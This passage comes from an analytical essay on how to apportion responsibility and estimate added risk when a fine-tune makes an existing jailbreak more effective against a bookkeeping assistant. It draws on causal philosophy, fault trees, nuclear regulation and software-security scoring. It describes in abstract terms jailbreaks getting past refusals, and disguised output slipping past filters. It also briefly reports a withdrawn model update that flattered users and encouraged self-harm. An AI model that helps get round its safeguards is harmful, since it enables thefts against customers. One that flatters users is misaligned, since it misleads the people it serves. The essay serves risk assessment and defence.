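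The result also depends on what each contributor would otherwise have done. Mu and Najib illustrate their method with two self-driving cars approaching a snowy junction. If they brake, the first has a 20% chance of failing to stop and the second a 60% chance. Neither brakes, and they crash. The method gives the first car a share of 0.64 and the second 0.24, because the first was better able to stop. The shares add up to 0.88 because, even if both had braked, they would still have had a 12% chance of crashing.

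In their calculation, anyone outside the group under consideration acts to make the harm as unlikely as possible. In the bookkeeping case, this means the attacker doesn't attack, so the starting rate is zero. The shares then depend on what else the firm could have done. If the best it could have done was to supply the original version, its share is still 18 points and the attacker's is 23. But if it could have refused to supply anything, and the service would then have offered no assistant, each gets 20.5.

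### Splitting one contributor into two

Suppose one person wrote the jailbreak and another used it, and neither could have succeeded without the other. The two attackers divide the 4 points equally, and they and the firm divide the 36 points equally, so each attacker gets 14 points and the firm gets 12. The firm's bill falls from $180,000 to $120,000, although its conduct and its effect on the model have not changed.

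If one company prepared the invoice data and another did the training, and the damage required both, the model change has two contributors and the attack has one. Each company then gets 12 points, 24 in total, and the attacker's share falls from 22 to 16. Every party therefore has an incentive to name more contributors on the other side. An investigator can prevent this by dividing the harm first between the model change and the attack route, then among the contributors to each. This keeps the firm's share at 18 however many people worked on the jailbreak. However, someone has to justify the grouping, and the bookkeeping service could reasonably count as a third side.

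A rival method sometimes gives different numbers. Braham and van Hees, in *Degrees of Causation*, start from the NESS test and favor a version of the Penrose–Banzhaf index, a measure of voting power. The ordinary index gives equal weight to every combination of the other contributors, rather than to every order in which they could join. For the fine-tune and the jailbreak, it also gives 18 and 22. With two companies behind the change and one attacker, it gives about 11.6 points to each company and 16.8 to the attacker, after the shares are rescaled to total 40. The difference is small, but there is no obvious reason why the attacker's share should depend on whether we count orders or combinations.

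### How close a contributor came to being decisive

Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility avoids the splitting problem because it doesn't divide responsibility among contributors. If a theft needed both the fine-tune and the jailbreak, each has the full degree of 1. If two people were behind the jailbreak, all three contributors have degree 1.

The measure instead depends on backups. In the story where Suzy's rock breaks the bottle just before Billy's would have, Chockler and Halpern give Suzy a degree of 1/2 and Billy 0. Similarly, if the attacker had a free model in reserve that would certainly have worked, the fine-tune's degree falls to 1/2 and the unused model's is 0. With ten such models in reserve, the fine-tune's degree is 1/11.

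These figures assume that an investigator may not suppose the reserve model would have failed for no reason. If that were allowed, the theft would depend on the fine-tune without any other change, and the fine-tune's degree of responsibility would return to 1. Chockler and Halpern discuss ruling out unreasonable suppositions of this kind.

A falling degree of responsibility is a reasonable measure of how much the fine-tune mattered to the outcome. It would be a poor rule for compensation, because the firm would owe less whenever another developer released a capable model, even though the customers' losses stayed the same. Chockler and Halpern don't offer it as a complete account of moral responsibility either. They deliberately leave out intentions and the other actions a person could have taken, both of which they consider necessary for moral questions.

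### Whether causation comes in degrees

All of these methods produce a number, but philosophers disagree about whether there is any fact for it to measure. Kaiserman (2016), in *Causal Contribution*, argues that causation has no degrees, but that causes can contribute to different extents. Similarly, if Alice and Bob surround a tree together, it makes no sense to say that Alice surrounded it more than Bob did, although she may have contributed more to surrounding it. Kaiserman (2017), in *Partial Liability*, concludes that a defendant should be liable only to the degree that the wrongdoing contributed to causing the loss. A court would then need to determine what fraction of the $1,000 the firm owes each customer.

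Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, goes further and argues that one thing can be more of a cause than another. In his view, the main theories of causation all leave room for this:

- If causing something means transferring energy to it, a strong person who lifts one side of a heavy table contributes more than either of the two people on the other side.
- If it means that the result would not have happened otherwise, a worker who picks 600 of 1,000 apples contributes more than one who picks 400.
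- If it means raising the probability of the result, a rainstorm contributes more to a car accident than slightly outdated glasses do.

The rainstorm comparison applies to the bookkeeping case. The jailbreak raises the success rate on the fine-tuned version by 40 points, and the fine-tune raises the jailbreak's success rate by 36, so the jailbreak is slightly more of a cause. The table example doesn't apply, because nobody would measure a fine-tune's contribution to a theft by the energy it transferred. The apple example doesn't fit the joint thefts, because each apple had one picker, while 360 thefts needed both factors and a single theft can't be divided into portions. Demirtas acknowledges a similar difficulty when several people kill someone.

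In *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, the philosopher Carolina Sartorio argues that comparisons of how much each cause contributed fail because there are two equally good ways to make them. We could measure how close a cause came to being sufficient for the outcome, or how close it came to being necessary. Her example is a dish made with black beans and cilantro. The beans make up most of the dish but could be replaced with other beans, while nothing could replace the small amount of cilantro. The beans contribute more if we measure by sufficiency, and the cilantro contributes more if we measure by necessity. Because no principle can settle which measure is right, she concludes that causation only appears to come in degrees.

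The measures of sufficiency and necessity agree in the basic bookkeeping example. The jailbreak is closer to sufficient because it succeeds 5% of the time on the original version, while plain requests to the fine-tuned version succeed 1% of the time. It is also closer to necessary because removing it leaves a 1% success rate, while removing the fine-tune leaves 5%. The measures always agree when there are only two factors and four success rates, because both depend on which factor does better alone.

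But suppose the attacker had a second jailbreak that worked equally well. The first jailbreak is now like the black beans, because removing it would leave the success rate at 41%. Removing the fine-tune would still lower the rate to 5%. The fine-tune is now the greater cause when measured by necessity, but the jailbreak is still the greater cause when measured by sufficiency. Real attackers usually have several jailbreaks to choose from, so Sartorio's problem matters in practice.

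Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* that degrees of causation are also unnecessary. Someone who calls X more of a cause than Y must have a reason, for example that X did more damage, was more negligent or raised the probability of harm more. That reason can justify a larger share of responsibility without any claim about degrees of causation. If one company director's actions cost a firm a million dollars and another's cost a hundred thousand, the amounts are enough to distinguish the two. If the second director was far more reckless, that is a separate fact, and it may matter more.

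They also deny that anyone could combine the various measures into one overall ranking. Their argument relies on a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, originally about combining voters' preferences. A fair method should work for any pattern of rankings, respect unanimous agreement, compare two causes without regard to a third, and not let the same measure decide every time. Arrow proved that no method can meet all of these conditions.

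Arrow's theorem needs at least three things to rank, so it doesn't apply to a dispute between one firm and one attacker. It also concerns only rankings, and an investigator who has success rates on a common scale can take a weighted average of them instead. The investigator would then have to defend the weights, as with the Shapley value.

Baron and colleagues limit their argument to causes of particular events and find it plausible that general causes differ in strength. The success rates describe attacks in general, so their argument doesn't contradict the statement that the fine-tune adds 36 points. They reject the further claim that the fine-tune was 45% of the cause of one customer's loss.

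In the latest reply, *Degrees of Token Causality*, Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026) see no need for a single correct measure. They point out that people readily judge particular causes as stronger or weaker, and that these judgments don't just reflect how confident people are. In one experiment on businesses that dumped waste, some participants were 100% confident that a business was a weak cause of the contamination. Degrees also help scientists choose among causes when there are too many to consider. For example, one map of the causes of obesity has 108 factors and about 300 links.

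However, the two sides are closer than they seem on how to divide a bill. Illari and colleagues agree that degrees of causation can't determine degrees of moral responsibility. Their argument supports using the 36 and 40 points to understand the attacks and decide what to fix first. Kaiserman's proposal for partial liability needs more justification than that, because a court has to choose one measure and defend it to the party that pays.

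### Fault, control and the cost of prevention

Courts have mostly divided losses by comparing fault. If a jury puts 10% of the fault on the firm and 90% on the attacker, the firm's share of the losses from the 360 joint thefts is $36,000. The weighted Shapley value with weights of one and nine gives the same split, but the jury has to justify the weights by what each party knew and did.

Comparing fault is awkward when one party is liable without having been careless, as a manufacturer can be for a defective product. Strassfeld's *Causal Comparisons* (1992) describes how courts complained of having to compare unlike things, which one California judge likened to comparing a quart of milk with a three-foot metal bar. Some scholars therefore proposed comparing causal contributions instead. The Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a model law for American states, tells juries to consider both the nature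 of each party's conduct and "the extent of the causal relation" between that conduct and the damage. By Strassfeld's count, at least sixteen states had adopted this mixed approach or a purely causal comparison for some or all cases.

Many lawyers consider the causal comparison nonsense, since one necessary cause can't be more necessary than another. The objection has merit for the 360 joint thefts, because each theft required both factors. Strassfeld still thinks causal comparisons are possible and sometimes useful, but expects any division based on them to be "rough and inexact".

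A more recent proposal, *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026), traces an AI system's behavior through a series of human choices, from the goal set for its training to the user's request. A party's share of responsibility grows with how specifically it intended the output and how well it could have foreseen the harm. Hilbert compares a one-sided die, whose maker knows exactly how it will land, with a fair die, whose maker chose only the odds. The attacker asked for a password-stealing program, so his intention was very specific. The firm chose only how its model would sort invoices, and its share depends on what it should have foreseen. Hilbert gives no formula for calculating percentages from these factors and expects courts to divide the shares by a rule, as they always have with fault.

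Buytaert suggests dividing the harm by control, which identifies who could have stopped the thefts. But the firm, the service and the attacker could each have prevented the joint thefts on their own, so control alone can't determine each one's share of the harm. It is more useful for deciding who must fix the problem.

Economists often prefer to put the loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. Suppose the firm could have found and repaired the weakness for $5,000, while the service would have needed a $20,000 filter. The firm would then bear the entire $360,000 of joint losses, so that it has a reason to make the cheaper fix. The attacker could have prevented the thefts at no cost, but he is the least likely to be deterred by liability.

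Dividing a loss into shares that add up to the total can weaken the incentive to prevent it. Suppose the repair would have cost $200,000 and prevented $360,000 in thefts. It would have been worth making, but a firm that expected to pay only its Shapley share of $180,000 would save money by doing nothing. Making each party liable for the full loss it could have prevented gives better incentives, even though the combined liability exceeds the total loss. A court can achieve much the same result by making a firm pay the full loss only if it was careless, provided the court can tell which precautions were worth taking.

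Dividing harm by what it would have cost each party to prevent it works only if someone knows those costs. The party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost may also have behaved better than the others, as when a careful service has a filter that could have stopped another company's mistake. This method is therefore better suited to setting duties in advance than to judging past conduct.

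### When the attacker can't pay

So far we have assumed that everyone pays. If the attacker disappears and each party owes only its own share, the customers collect $36,000 from the firm under the jury's division by fault, or $180,000 under the Shapley value, and bear the rest of the loss themselves.

Joint and several liability shifts that risk to the defendants. Each party liable for an indivisible harm owes the victim the whole amount, and a party that pays more than its share can try to recover the excess from the others. The customers could then collect the full cost of the joint thefts from the firm without waiting for a principled way to divide the harm, and the firm would have to pursue the attacker for the attacker's share.

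The rule is controversial because a party with a small share of the fault may have to pay everyone's share. Strassfeld notes that California's highest court kept the rule in 1978, after the state began comparing fault, but voters narrowed it in 1986. Kaiserman's principle of partial liability conflicts with the rule because it would limit the firm's liability to its own contribution. Full liability seems fair for a firm that carelessly weakened a safeguard it had promised to maintain, because the safeguard was meant to catch thieves and its failure would predictably let one get away. It seems harsh for a firm whose test was slightly less thorough than it should have been.

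Neither rule removes the uncertainty about which thefts needed the fine-tune. Each of the 410 customers can show an 88% probability that theirs did. If a court requires only a probability above 50%, all 410 can win, and the firm may owe $410,000, although it contributed to only about $360,000 of the losses. If the original version had failed 30% of the time, the probability would be 27%, and no customer could win, even though the fine-tune was responsible for about 110 extra thefts. Paying each customer in proportion to the probability would avoid both results. That discount reflects doubt about whether the firm caused the loss, while partial liability assigns the firm a share even when nobody doubts that it contributed.

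Hilbert suggests borrowing from industries with similar problems. Under American law on toxic waste sites, each contributor is liable for its share of the cleanup and must prove any claim that it owes less. A tax on every vaccine dose pays for a compensation fund, and about 60% of the fund's awards are settlements in which the government never finds that the vaccine caused the injury. Operators of nuclear plants contribute to a common insurance pool. Such a pool would pay the bookkeeping customers before anyone calculated shares. But a firm that paid a flat charge whether or not it tested its model would have less reason to test.

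### Calculating responsibility across an AI supply chain

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang et al., 2026) proposes making responsibility "computable" for AI agents, whose developers, add-on makers and operators may be different companies. It defines a party's causal contribution as how much the probability of the harm would fall if that party's relevant decisions were removed from the actual events. Under this proposal, a party's responsibility is proportional to its contribution if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and is otherwise zero. Any responsibility not assigned to a particular party goes to institutions that could have closed the gap, for example through standards or monitoring.

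In the bookkeeping case, the firm's contribution is 41 − 5 = 36 points. The attacker's is 40 points if the calculation removes only the jailbreak. Rescaled to total 100%, these become about 47% and 53%, close to the Shapley shares of 45% and 55%.

The calculation depends heavily on foreseeability, which can only be yes or no. If a competent modifier should have anticipated the weakness, the firm has 47% of the responsibility, and otherwise it has none. The formula doesn't determine who takes on that 47% when the firm has none. It could pass to the attacker or to institutions, because Hu and colleagues define the institutions' share as whatever is left over and give no separate way to calculate it.

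Removing one party at a time also fails when two parties supply the same thing. If two models each supplied a working program at the same time, both developers have a contribution of zero. The Shapley value would give them half each, because it also includes what each model adds when the other is absent.

Hu and colleagues divide responsibility into dimensions such as law, ethics and professional practice, and combine them using weights that people choose for each setting. They argue that writing the weights down makes disagreements about values visible and open to challenge. This is an advantage over an unexplained percentage, but two honest investigators could still reach different answers from the same records.

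Hu and colleagues' experiments test only part of their proposal. They trained monitors to predict from an agent's early steps whether it would fail, and the monitors did much better than chance on four benchmarks. In one set of web tasks, agents that had made a badly aimed search had a 51% risk of failure. Hu and colleagues use that warning sign as evidence against the developer of the agent's search add-on. But a badly aimed search may predict failure without causing it, and the monitor doesn't show what would have happened with a better add-on. Finding that out would require rerunning the task with only the add-on changed.

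Mu and Najib's method needs even more information, including every action open to each party and the probability of every result. An investigator rarely has this for an attacker, whose other options are mostly unknown. Four success rates are enough to measure the effect of a single model change, provided someone has kept the earlier version of the model and can reproduce the attack.

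## Estimating the added risk before release

The invoice firm must decide whether to ship its fine-tuned model before any theft has occurred. Even if the firm has measured all four success rates, it can't tell how many thefts to expect, because that also depends on how often attackers will use the jailbreak. Engineers who assess the safety of power plants and aircraft have a standard way to combine such numbers.

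### The example as a fault tree

A fault tree starts with an unwanted outcome, the top event, and works back to the basic events that could lead to it. *Fault Tree Analysis*, an overview from the engineering association IEEE, describes two main ways to connect events: an OR gate, where the event above occurs if any of the events below it occurs, and an AND gate, where it occurs only if all of them do.

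In the example, the top event is that the assistant writes a working password-stealing program. Assume again that neither the fine-tune nor the jailbreak ever blocks an attack. Then 1% of attempts are easy and work on either version without a jailbreak, 4% are medium and need only the jailbreak, 36% are hard and need both the jailbreak and the fine-tune, and 59% always fail.

```
The assistant writes a working program
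└── OR
    ├── easy attempt
    ├── AND
    │   ├── medium attempt
    │   └── attacker uses the jailbreak
    └── AND
        ├── hard attempt
        ├── attacker uses the jailbreak
        └── service runs the fine-tuned version
```

A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of basic events that together suffice for the top event. This tree has three:

- {easy attempt}
- {medium attempt, jailbreak}
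- {hard attempt, jailbreak, fine-tune}

The combinations listed in a fault tree resemble the sets of conditions in the NESS test, but they are combinations that might occur, whereas an investigator applies the NESS test to conditions that actually occurred. The fine-tune appears in only one set, alongside the jailbreak. Testing with plain requests can reveal only the easy attempts.

Let *f* be the probability that an attempt meets the fine-tuned version, and *j* the probability that it uses the jailbreak. If the two are independent of each other and of how hard the attempt is, the chance that an attempt succeeds is:

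Q = 0.01 + 0.04*j* + 0.36*fj*

Testing gave the firm every number in this formula except *j*. IEEE's overview calls a basic event "undeveloped" when the analyst has not examined its causes, either because they are out of scope or because there are no data. The attacker's choice of method is usually an undeveloped event.

### A thousand attempts

Suppose the service will receive 1,000 misuse attempts in the coming year, and 100 of them will use the jailbreak. On the original version, the 900 plain attempts produce 9 working programs and the 100 jailbreak attempts produce 5, for a total of 14. On the fine-tuned version, the plain attempts still produce 9, but the jailbreak attempts produce 41, for a total of 50, so the fine-tune adds 36 working programs.

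| Attempts that use the jailbreak | Successes, original version | Successes, fine-tuned version | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 100 | 14 | 50 | 36 |
| 500 | 30 | 210 | 180 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 410 | 360 |

The same fine-tune can therefore add nothing or add 360 thefts, depending on how often attackers use the jailbreak. If nobody uses it, the firm is right that its change is harmless. An estimate such as "this change adds 36 successful attacks per 1,000 attempts" is incomplete unless it also states the assumption that one attempt in ten uses the jailbreak.

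### Two measures of importance

Engineers use importance measures to rank the events in a fault tree. The statistician Z. W. Birnbaum proposed one in 1969. Rausand, in *Component Importance*, gives several equivalent ways to calculate it when the components are independent. Birnbaum's measure is the rate at which the risk changes as one component's probability of failure changes. It also equals the risk when the component has failed minus the risk when it is working, and the probability that the system is in a state where the outcome depends on that component.

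The Birnbaum measure for the fine-tune is 0.36*j*, where *j* is the share of attempts that use the jailbreak. If one attempt in ten uses it, the measure is 0.036, so the choice of version changes the outcome of 3.6% of attempts. If nobody uses it, the measure is zero. When a factor matters only in combination with another, its Birnbaum importance is proportional to how common the other factor is.

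The jailbreak's Birnbaum measure is 0.04 + 0.36*f*, which is 0.04 for the original version and 0.40 for the fine-tuned one. Jailbreak use is the least certain number in the calculation, and if the firm underestimates it by 100 attempts, its forecast will be 4 thefts too low for the original version and 40 too low for the fine-tuned one. Rausand suggests starting with rough estimates and then collecting good data on the components with the highest Birnbaum measures. For the firm, that means asking the bookkeeping service for records of past attacks before spending more on precise success rates.

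The Fussell–Vesely measure is the probability that at least one minimal cut set containing the component has occurred, given that the top event has occurred. Here, it is the share of expected thefts to which the component contributed. With 100 jailbreak attempts, that share is 72% (36/50) for the fine-tune and 80% (40/50) for the jailbreak. If every attempt used the jailbreak, the figures would be 88% and 98%, the same overlapping percentages as for the 410 thefts.

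The two measures can differ greatly. If the service blocks every easy attempt and only one attempt in 1,000 uses the jailbreak, the fine-tune has a Fussell–Vesely measure of 90% but a Birnbaum measure of only 0.00036, and the service should expect less than one theft in 1,000 attempts. The Fussell–Vesely measure is useful for deciding which combinations to investigate, but a release decision depends on how many thefts the change will add.

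The Birnbaum measure doesn't depend on the component's own probability, so the firm can calculate it before anyone runs the fine-tuned version. The Fussell–Vesely measure would be zero at that point, so the firm has to calculate it as if the release had already happened.

Rausand's results for backup systems suggest that modifiers could also underestimate the risk of weakening a very reliable safeguard, because it seems able to spare a few percentage points. Consider an attack that must defeat two independent safeguards, one that fails 1% of the time and one that fails 10% of the time. The Birnbaum measure is 0.10 for the stronger safeguard and 0.01 for the weaker one. Adding 5 percentage points to the stronger safeguard's failure rate therefore adds 5 successful attacks per 1,000 attempts, while the same change to the weaker safeguard adds 0.5. The Fussell–Vesely measure doesn't show this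 difference, because the only minimal cut set contains both failures and so both score 100%.

### When the change attracts attackers

All of these calculations hold *j* fixed while the firm changes the model. Holding it fixed is reasonable for two unrelated pumps, but attackers choose their methods. If they learn that the jailbreak now works two times in five on the bookkeeping assistant, more of them will use it there.

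Suppose the fine-tune raises the number of jailbreak attempts from 100 to 500. The 500 plain attempts produce 5 working programs and the 500 jailbreak attempts produce 205, for a total of 210. That total should be compared with the 14 expected without the fine-tune, when only 100 attempts would have used the jailbreak. The fine-tune therefore adds 196 working programs, more than five times the 36 the firm would predict by assuming independence.

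The increase has two parts. The 100 attempts that would have used the jailbreak anyway produce 36 more successes. The 400 attempts that switch from plain requests to the jailbreak each gain 40 percentage points, which adds 160. In general, if the share of attempts that use the jailbreak rises from *j*₀ to *j*₁, the added successes per attempt are:

0.36*j*₀ + 0.40(*j*₁ − *j*₀)

Assuming independence means setting the second term to zero. This usually underestimates the risk, because a weakness usually attracts attackers. The total number of attempts might also rise. If it doubled to 2,000 and half of them used the jailbreak, there would be 420 successes. Some of the new attackers would have moved from other assistants, though, so thefts worldwide would rise by less than thefts on this service.

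Rausand warns that Birnbaum's definition doesn't work when components depend on each other. The simple remedy is to calculate the whole risk with and without the change, and to let jailbreak use differ between the two. The firm won't know how many attempts will use the jailbreak after the change, but it can estimate a range. If it thinks there is a one-in-five chance that use will rise to 500 attempts and otherwise expects it to stay at 100, the average number of added successes is 0.8 × 36 + 0.2 × 196 = 68, nearly double the 36 expected if use were certain to stay at 100. The upper limit for this jailbreak is 396 added successes, if all 1,000 attempts use it.

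### How nuclear regulators judge a change

Operators of nuclear power plants often want to change equipment or procedures in ways that slightly increase the risk of an accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a method for deciding which increases to allow, described in Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018). Operators may use another method if they can justify it.

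The main measure is core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor per year that severely damage the fuel. The NRC looks at both the increase and the total:

| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor per year | The NRC's response |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers the change without requiring a calculation of the total |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the operator can reasonably show that the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
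| More than 1 in 100,000 | Would not normally consider it |

A matching set of limits, ten times stricter, applies to accidents that release a large amount of radioactive material before emergency measures can protect people nearby. Even for the smallest increases, the NRC wants an operator to look for ways to reduce the risk if the total appears to be well above 1 in 10,000. The limits are approximate, and the NRC's review becomes more intensive as the calculated risk gets closer to one of them.

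Besides meeting the limits, the change must comply with existing regulations, keep sufficient safety margins and preserve defense in depth, meaning several layers of protection that don't all rely on the same thing. The operator then has to monitor the change's effects. The NRC doesn't accept a calculated risk as the only evidence that the layers remain balanced, because the calculation can't include failures nobody has thought of.

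To assess defense in depth, operators must consider common-cause failures, in which one event disables several components at once. The NRC tells them to check whether a change introduces a new cause of such failures, makes an existing one more likely, links components that used to be separate, or weakens a protection against joint failure. The invoice firm did not do this kind of check.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed letting reactor operators use numerical limits to decide whether they can make a change without its approval. The change would have to increase the frequency of core damage by less than 1 in 2 million per year and leave the total below 1 in 10,000 per year. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the NRC, supported the approach in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), but noted that operators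 had detailed guidance on calculating the risk and little on judging whether margins and defense in depth were still adequate. It advised the NRC to examine those judgments in its early audits.

### What carries over to AI

The most useful idea to borrow is that a change must pass two tests, one of the risk it adds and one of the total risk. In the earlier example of ten developers who each added 4 percentage points to an attack's success rate, a ceiling of 20% on the total would have stopped the fifth developer's change.

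The bookkeeping service could adopt a rule with the same structure, here with invented limits. It might accept any change that adds fewer than 5 successful attacks per 1,000 attempts, accept an increase of 5 to 50 only if the total stays below 100, and reject anything larger. If jailbreak use stays at 100 attempts, the fine-tune adds 36 successes for a total of 50, and the service accepts it. If use rises to 500, the fine-tune adds 196 and the service rejects it, even though the model and the tests are the same.

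This sensitivity to attackers' behavior is the main reason not to copy the nuclear method unchanged. An earthquake doesn't become more likely because an operator has weakened a pump. The hazards listed in the NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020) are overwhelmingly natural events and accidents, such as tsunamis and mussels clogging a water intake. A major NRC study of the consequences of reactor accidents explicitly excludes terrorism and sabotage. Analysts of AI misuse are studying deliberate acts, so they can't exclude them.

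AI developers also lack the kind of evidence that supports nuclear risk estimates. Reactor operators have decades of records on how often valves and pumps fail, while a jailbreak's measured success rate may be out of date as soon as somebody improves the wording. The NRC distinguishes uncertainty about the numbers in a risk model, about whether the model is right, and about what it omits. It considers the size of an omitted risk difficult or impossible to determine, and risk estimates for AI models omit jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet.

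Finally, the NRC derived its limits from a public safety goal, under which a nuclear plant may add only 0.1% to the other risks people face. Nobody has set a comparable goal for password theft by AI assistants, so the service would have to choose and justify its own.

These problems weaken the case for a precise threshold more than the case for doing the calculation. If a firm writes down its assumption about attackers, the service can check that assumption against its own records. The NRC varies doubtful assumptions to see whether the decision changes, and this practice is more valuable here than in a power plant. In the bookkeeping example, the decision changes, so the firm should repair the model or find better evidence before releasing it.

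### How software security records combined weaknesses

Software engineers have long dealt with flaws that are dangerous only in combination. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of software flaw types maintained by the nonprofit MITRE, defines a composite as two or more distinct weaknesses that must all be present at the same time for a vulnerability to arise. Removing any one of them eliminates or sharply reduces the risk. One example is cross-site request forgery (*CWE-352*), in which a malicious web page makes a visitor's browser send commands to another site where the visitor is logged in.

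A composite differs from a chain, which MITRE defines as a sequence in which one weakness directly creates the conditions for another. In one such chain, a program may miscalculate how much memory it needs because a number is too large to store, and then write data past the end of the space it reserved. The distinction helps with attribution. If a modifier gives an assistant a new tool and the tool creates a vulnerability, the modifier started a chain. The invoice fine-tune is closer to part of a composite, because the jailbreak existed before it.

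The fit isn't perfect, since the jailbreak sometimes works on the original version. MITRE's *Chains and Composites* allows for a weakness that isn't essential but changes the nature of the combined vulnerability. For example, some programs let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder, but only files with certain names. An error in how the program handles a special character can let the attacker reach files with other names too. The fine-tune similarly widens the range of requests for which the jailbreak works.

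MITRE also suggests that chains and composites may explain why security scanners disagree, since one tool might report one part of a combination while another reports a different part. The original developer and the invoice firm had the same problem with their separate tests.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of individual vulnerabilities from 0 to 10, has guidance for scoring attacks that combine several. The user guide for version 3.1 describes one flaw that does severe damage but requires an account on the machine, and another that does little damage but lets a remote attacker run commands if a user is tricked into helping. The first rates 7.8 and the second 6.3. An attacker who uses the second flaw to reach the first can do severe damage remotely, so the combination rates 8.8. The guide offers this as advice for analysts, not as a formal part of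 the score.

A firm could record a model change the same way, by listing each component of a possible attack, who controls it and what happens when someone removes it. But CWE and CVSS can't replace testing, because they describe only combinations that somebody has already thought of. A CVSS base score also measures how severe a vulnerability is, not how many attackers will use it, so it would be the same whether the change added 36 thefts or 196.

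### How AI developers treat a changed model

Developers with published safety policies have handled changed models by retesting them, assuming that their safeguards will fail, or relying on other safeguards.

Rules for retesting have mostly focused on gains in capability. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered incremental updates with an unexpectedly significant increase in capability. It also covered major changes in how OpenAI offered an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning or releasing the weights, if these changes made earlier reports on capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applicable. Anthropic's policy in August 2025 required a full assessment only when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 that month, it judged that the update did not meet this standard but ran safety tests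 anyway. It published them in an addendum to the earlier model's system card, which describes that model's tests and safeguards.

A rule based on capability wouldn't cover the invoice fine-tune, because the fine-tune doesn't make the model any better at programming. Williams and colleagues point out that a modifier can increase risk by improving a model's capabilities or by compromising its safety features. One of the obligations they discuss is testing a modified model for new dangerous capabilities, but the firm would pass that test. For this problem, it would be better to require a retest after any change that could affect how the model responds to attacks, however small its effect on capability. The retest would at least run the same set of known jailbreaks on the old and new versions, and add the four-cell test for any change that the developer can switch on and off.

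OpenAI took the more pessimistic approach before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in 2025. Its researchers assumed attackers would remove the model's refusals, so they fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that the fine-tuned model still performed worse than o3, an OpenAI model that had not reached the company's "High" risk threshold in either field.

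This kind of test has a clear advantage when nobody can control what happens to a model after release. Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so defenses can only make tampering more burdensome.

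However, a worst-case test can't measure what a particular modifier added. Suppose the original model would write a working program in 70% of attempts with no safeguards. An assessor who starts from that figure has already counted the harm that any weakening of refusals could do, so the invoice fine-tune adds nothing to the figure. The test helps the original developer decide whether to release the weights, but the firm still needs the comparison between 14 and 50 successes to decide whether to ship its own version.

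Developers that keep their weights private more often rely on several safeguards together. Some write a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues describe one for a hypothetical developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025). In their example, testers estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer then uses a mathematical model to estimate how much misuse that effort will deter, and keeps updating the estimate after release. The evidence applies to the version the testers attacked, so a fine-tune that makes a jailbreak eight times as successful would undermine the argument until somebody repeated the tests.

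### When another safeguard can count

The argument for crediting another safeguard is that customers lose their passwords only if an attack gets through every layer. No single layer is perfect, so a rule that judged each one alone would block many useful changes that put nobody at risk. If the service adds a filter that catches 90% of password-stealing programs, the 50 expected successes fall to 5 and the fine-tune's contribution falls from 36 to 3.6. Under the invented limits, the service could then accept the fine-tune without looking at the total.

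That calculation assumes that the filter works equally well against every attack. But a jailbreak might make the model write the program in a disguised form that would also get past the filter. Suppose the filter misses 10% of programs from plain requests but 60% of those from the jailbreak. The fine-tuned version then produces 0.9 + 24.6 = 25.5 successes, against 0.9 + 3 = 3.9 for the original. The change adds 21.6 successes, six times the estimate under that assumption. Before counting the filter as reducing the risk, the firm or the service must test it on the programs that attackers actually get from the fine-tuned model.

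The change can also weaken a safeguard without altering it. If the service closes an account after three misuse attempts, and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker with the jailbreak has about a 14% chance of succeeding before losing the account. If each attempt has a 41% chance, the attacker's overall chance rises to about 79%. The safeguard worked mainly because attackers used to need many attempts.

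A safeguard also has to be present wherever people run the model. If the firm delivers its version only to the bookkeeping service, the service's filter protects every customer. If the firm also posts the weights online, it can't count the filter as protection on other people's computers. Casper and colleagues say that anyone with access to an open-weight model can trivially disable external filters. They see more promise in removing dangerous material from the training data, since users can't easily get a model to reveal what it never learned. The evidence so far suggests that this works better for keeping whole areas of science out of a model than for teaching it to refuse requests. It is unclear how well it could work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

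Someone must also be responsible for keeping the safeguard in place. Otherwise, the firm may weaken the model because the service has a filter, while the service loosens the filter because the original model refused most dangerous requests. Each decision looks safe if the other party's protection stays the same. The NRC addresses a related problem by asking operators to show that they aren't relying too heavily on procedures to make up for weaker equipment. For the bookkeeping assistant, a contract could require the service to run the filter and tell the firm before changing it.

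The credit given to other safeguards should also depend on whether anyone can correct a mistake. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month and OpenAI could not recall. A service that hosts its own assistant can offer a changed model to a few customers first, watch for jailbreaks, and restore the old version if they succeed too often. A firm that publishes the weights needs convincing evidence that its other safeguards work before the first download.

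## Reconstructing the causes after an incident

After a theft, an investigator can work only with what the parties kept, whereas the invoice firm could choose what to measure before release. If the bookkeeping service saved neither the attacker's text nor the fine-tuned weights, nobody can rerun the attack.

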